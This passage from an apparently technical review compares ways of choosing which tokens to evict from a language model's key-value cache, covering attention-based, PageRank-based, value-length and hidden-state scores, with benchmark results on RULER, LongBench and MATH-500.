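Park and colleagues' eviction tests give more direct evidence. ValueDiff scores each token by how far its value vector is from the mean, and FastCAOTE multiplies that score by a/(1 − a), where a is the token's observed attention weight. This factor comes from the exact formula for how far deleting a token moves a head's output, so it should help if later queries attend like earlier ones. On RULER, it made results worse for all eleven models at both cache sizes. With a 2,048-token cache, Llama 3.1-8B kept 78.8% of its full score with the factor and 88.1% without it, while Qwen3-4B kept 71.7% with it and 95.2% without it. On LongBench, the two methods scored about the same on the Llama models.

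These tests deleted tokens after every block of 128, so nearly all the queries that produced the weights came long before the question. The formula is correct for the query whose weight it uses, but the token is no longer needed for that query.

### Predicting later attention

Kim and Park tested directly whether attention at one position predicts attention at later ones, using essays and one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the latest query's weights with a score based on PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages. A token gets a high PageRank score if tokens with high scores attend to it. The calculation repeats the step

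r ← α r P + (1 − α) u

Here r holds the current scores, P holds the attention weights between cached tokens, u holds the starting scores, and α is 0.85. The PageRank scores predicted later attention better than the latest query's weights did. Deleting tokens by these scores also changed the model's next-token predictions less.

However, PageRank is better understood as a way of smoothing the attention weights than as a trace of how information moves. If token C attends to B and B attends to A in the same layer, both transfers happen at once, so C gets nothing from A by way of B until a later layer.

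Their eviction method, PRKV, also multiplies this score by the length of the token's value vector. A test on LongBench with Qwen3-8B separated the two parts for one version of PRKV. The full-cache score was 47.3.

| Score used for eviction | 25% deleted | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 46.7 | 45.1 | 41.9 | 35.1 |
| PageRank alone | 46.7 | 45.0 | 41.9 | 35.9 |
| Value length alone | 48.8 | 48.5 | 44.7 | 35.2 |
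| PageRank × value length | 47.9 | 48.8 | 45.8 | 39.1 |

PageRank alone was hardly better than SnapKV. Value length, which ignores attention, beat both until 90% of the tokens had been removed. At that point, multiplying value length by PageRank added almost four points, so attention was most useful when the fewest tokens were kept. Value length alone would probably do worse in Llama models, as it did in the ValueDiff tests.

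The same complication affects Expected Attention, which estimates the weights that future queries will give. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) notes that the method also multiplies these estimates by the length of the projected value, so some of its large lead over SnapKV on RULER may come from the values rather than from predicting future queries.

### Measuring a token's influence on later text

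Choosing which tokens to evict requires knowing each token's forward influence, meaning its effect on what the model writes afterwards. Kolawole and Smith measured this for chains of reasoning that led to a correct answer. They overwrote 32 tokens at a time with filler, had the model write its answer again, and marked those tokens as important if the answer changed.

They then looked for a cheap signal that predicts these labels, and found it in the hidden states. For layer l and position t, they measured how far the hidden state moved from one token to the next:

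g(t) = |h(t) − h(t − 1)|

In layers 7 to 13 of the Llama model, a large change tended to mark an important token, while in layers 18 to 25 it tended to mark a dispensable one. The changes drift as the text grows, so Kolawole and Smith standardise each against its average and spread over the latest 64 tokens. Their score is the standardised change in layer 10 minus that in layer 21. The change in either layer tracked importance more closely than cumulative attention, which H2O uses.

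Chen and colleagues found an even weaker relation for attention. They split documents into paragraphs, removed one paragraph at a time, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. They compared this drop with the attention the paragraph had received from the last position, averaged over all heads in the last four layers, and found a Spearman correlation of −0.004.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test covered only 136 paragraphs, which gives a margin of error of about 0.17. Most paragraphs in a long document are also irrelevant to any one question, so the order of their effects is mostly noise. If only five of the 136 mattered, and attention ranked those five first and all the others at random, rho would still be only about 0.11. Attention did not achieve even that ranking, since some of the most useful paragraphs received almost no attention. But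 the test averaged attention over all heads, which is a crude way to use it, and AT2 did much better by learning which heads to rely on.

The paper's eviction results confirm that SnapKV misses information, at least on RULER. The repair step replaces tokens SnapKV kept that have a near-copy in the cache with deleted tokens that have none. With half of each 8,000-token text deleted, this raised Qwen3-4B's RULER score from 55.5 to 67.2. On LongBench, it lowered the score from 32.6 to 32.0. The repaired scores for SnapKV and for PyramidKV, a related method that selects different tokens, are identical in every RULER test, which may indicate an error.

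### Selectors that choose again for every query

The best evidence that attention identifies the tokens a model needs comes from methods that keep the whole cache and read only part of it at each step. Quest, as Dehghanighobadi and Fischer describe it, divides the cache into pages and uses the current query to estimate which pages matter. SeerAttention trains a small gating network to choose blocks of tokens by imitating the model's own attention. In DeepSeek's V3.2 models of 2025, a small scoring network, similarly trained to match the attention weights of the full model, selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. DeepSeek reported benchmark scores close to those of the previous version, which attended to every token.

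These selectors choose tokens after the query arrives and can choose differently for the next query, so they don't have to predict which tokens will be needed later. Their success suggests that attention identifies most of what a model needs at that moment, and that eviction fails largely because attention changes. DeepSeek also continued training the model with the selector in place, so the model could adapt to reading fewer tokens. Adding a selector to a finished model might reduce the quality of its output more.

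Skipping tokens with little attention is fairly safe because, by the formula for deleting several tokens at once, a small share of the weight can change a head's output a lot only if the skipped values are far from the kept ones. With a sink, however, even a small share can contain everything useful. In the four-token example, keeping only token 1 preserves 91% of the attention but loses everything the other three tokens supplied, and the output changes from (0.162, 0.044) to (−0.02, 0.01).

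Kolawole and Smith's full method shows that current attention is useful even when a system deletes tokens. Every 128 steps, it recomputes how much the latest eight queries attend to the cached keys in one layer, and uses the result to decide which tokens to keep. With room for 512 tokens, the Llama model solved 66.5% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 57.8% under a simpler version that relied on changes in hidden state. Most of the problems that only the full method solved were ones where the model had repeated itself until it reached the length limit under the simpler version. The full method also fills space that the simpler version leaves empty, but the extra space alone can't explain the gain, because filling it according to the hidden-state score lowered accuracy.

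### Good deletion rules and faithful explanations

A deletion rule only has to separate the tokens to keep from those to delete. If there is room for 2,000 tokens and the answer depends on 20, the rule can rank those 20 last among the 2,000 and still keep them all. A heatmap with the same ranking would be useless for identifying the tokens the answer depends on.

If two sentences state the same fact, a deletion rule can safely drop either one, but a faithful explanation has to show which sentence the model used, or that either would have been enough. A deletion rule should usually keep attention sinks such as the opening marker, but highlighting them in a heatmap does not help explain why the model gave a particular answer.

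Kolawole and Smith's results show that a more accurate measure of importance does not always make a better rule for deleting tokens. Changes in hidden state tracked the importance of reasoning steps more closely than cumulative attention did. But the Llama model, with room for 1,024 tokens, solved 63.2% of the problems with the method based on hidden states and 66.7% with H2O, which uses cumulative attention.
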